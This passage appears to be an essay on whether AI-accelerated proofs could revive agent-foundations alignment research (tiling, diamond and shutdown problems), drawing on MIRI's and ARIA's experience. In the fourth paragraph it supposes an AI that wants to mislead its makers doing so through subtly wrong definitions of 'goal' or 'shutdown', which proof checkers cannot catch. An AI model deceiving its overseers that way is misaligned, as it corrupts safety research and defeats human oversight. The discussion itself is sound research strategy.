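MIRI closed its agent foundations team because its leaders did not expect significant results in time. Faster proofs weaken that reason for some of the team's problems. Demski and his colleagues have listed conditions that they think would be enough for a more realistic tiling theorem, and an AI could try to prove the theorem or find a counterexample. But nobody has written down what a solution to the diamond problem would have to satisfy in a universe whose physics is still partly unknown, so there is no theorem for an AI to prove. The requirements for the shutdown problem are fairly clear, but researchers have mostly proved that particular designs fail, and a solution needs a new idea.

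Suppose, for illustration, that a line of theory would take ten years, six for proofs and four for finding the right definitions. If AI made the proofs instant, the work would take four years. That would be a great improvement if general AI were ten years away. But the progress in AI that speeds up the proofs may also bring general AI closer, and if it is only three years away, the theory will be late unless AI also helps with the definitions.

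ARIA's experience suggests that this is a real difficulty. Its programme aimed at practical tools rather than a theory of ideal agents, and it had far more money than MIRI's theorists. Yet within two years, AI progress had made one part of the programme unnecessary and the assumptions behind another outdated.

MIRI's leaders would leave the remaining work to people with enhanced minds rather than to AI. They complain that too few people can tell a sound proposal from a bad one, and this problem would apply equally to proposals written by machines. A proof checker partly solves it for theorems, because it can reject an invalid argument however persuasive. It cannot verify that a new definition of "goal" or "shutdown" captures what matters, so an AI that wanted to mislead its makers would have its best opportunity in the definitions.

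In the revised plan, Ammann assumes that AI agents can do much of the mathematical work without people having to trust them blindly, but adds that how much they can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030 is one of the programme's open questions.
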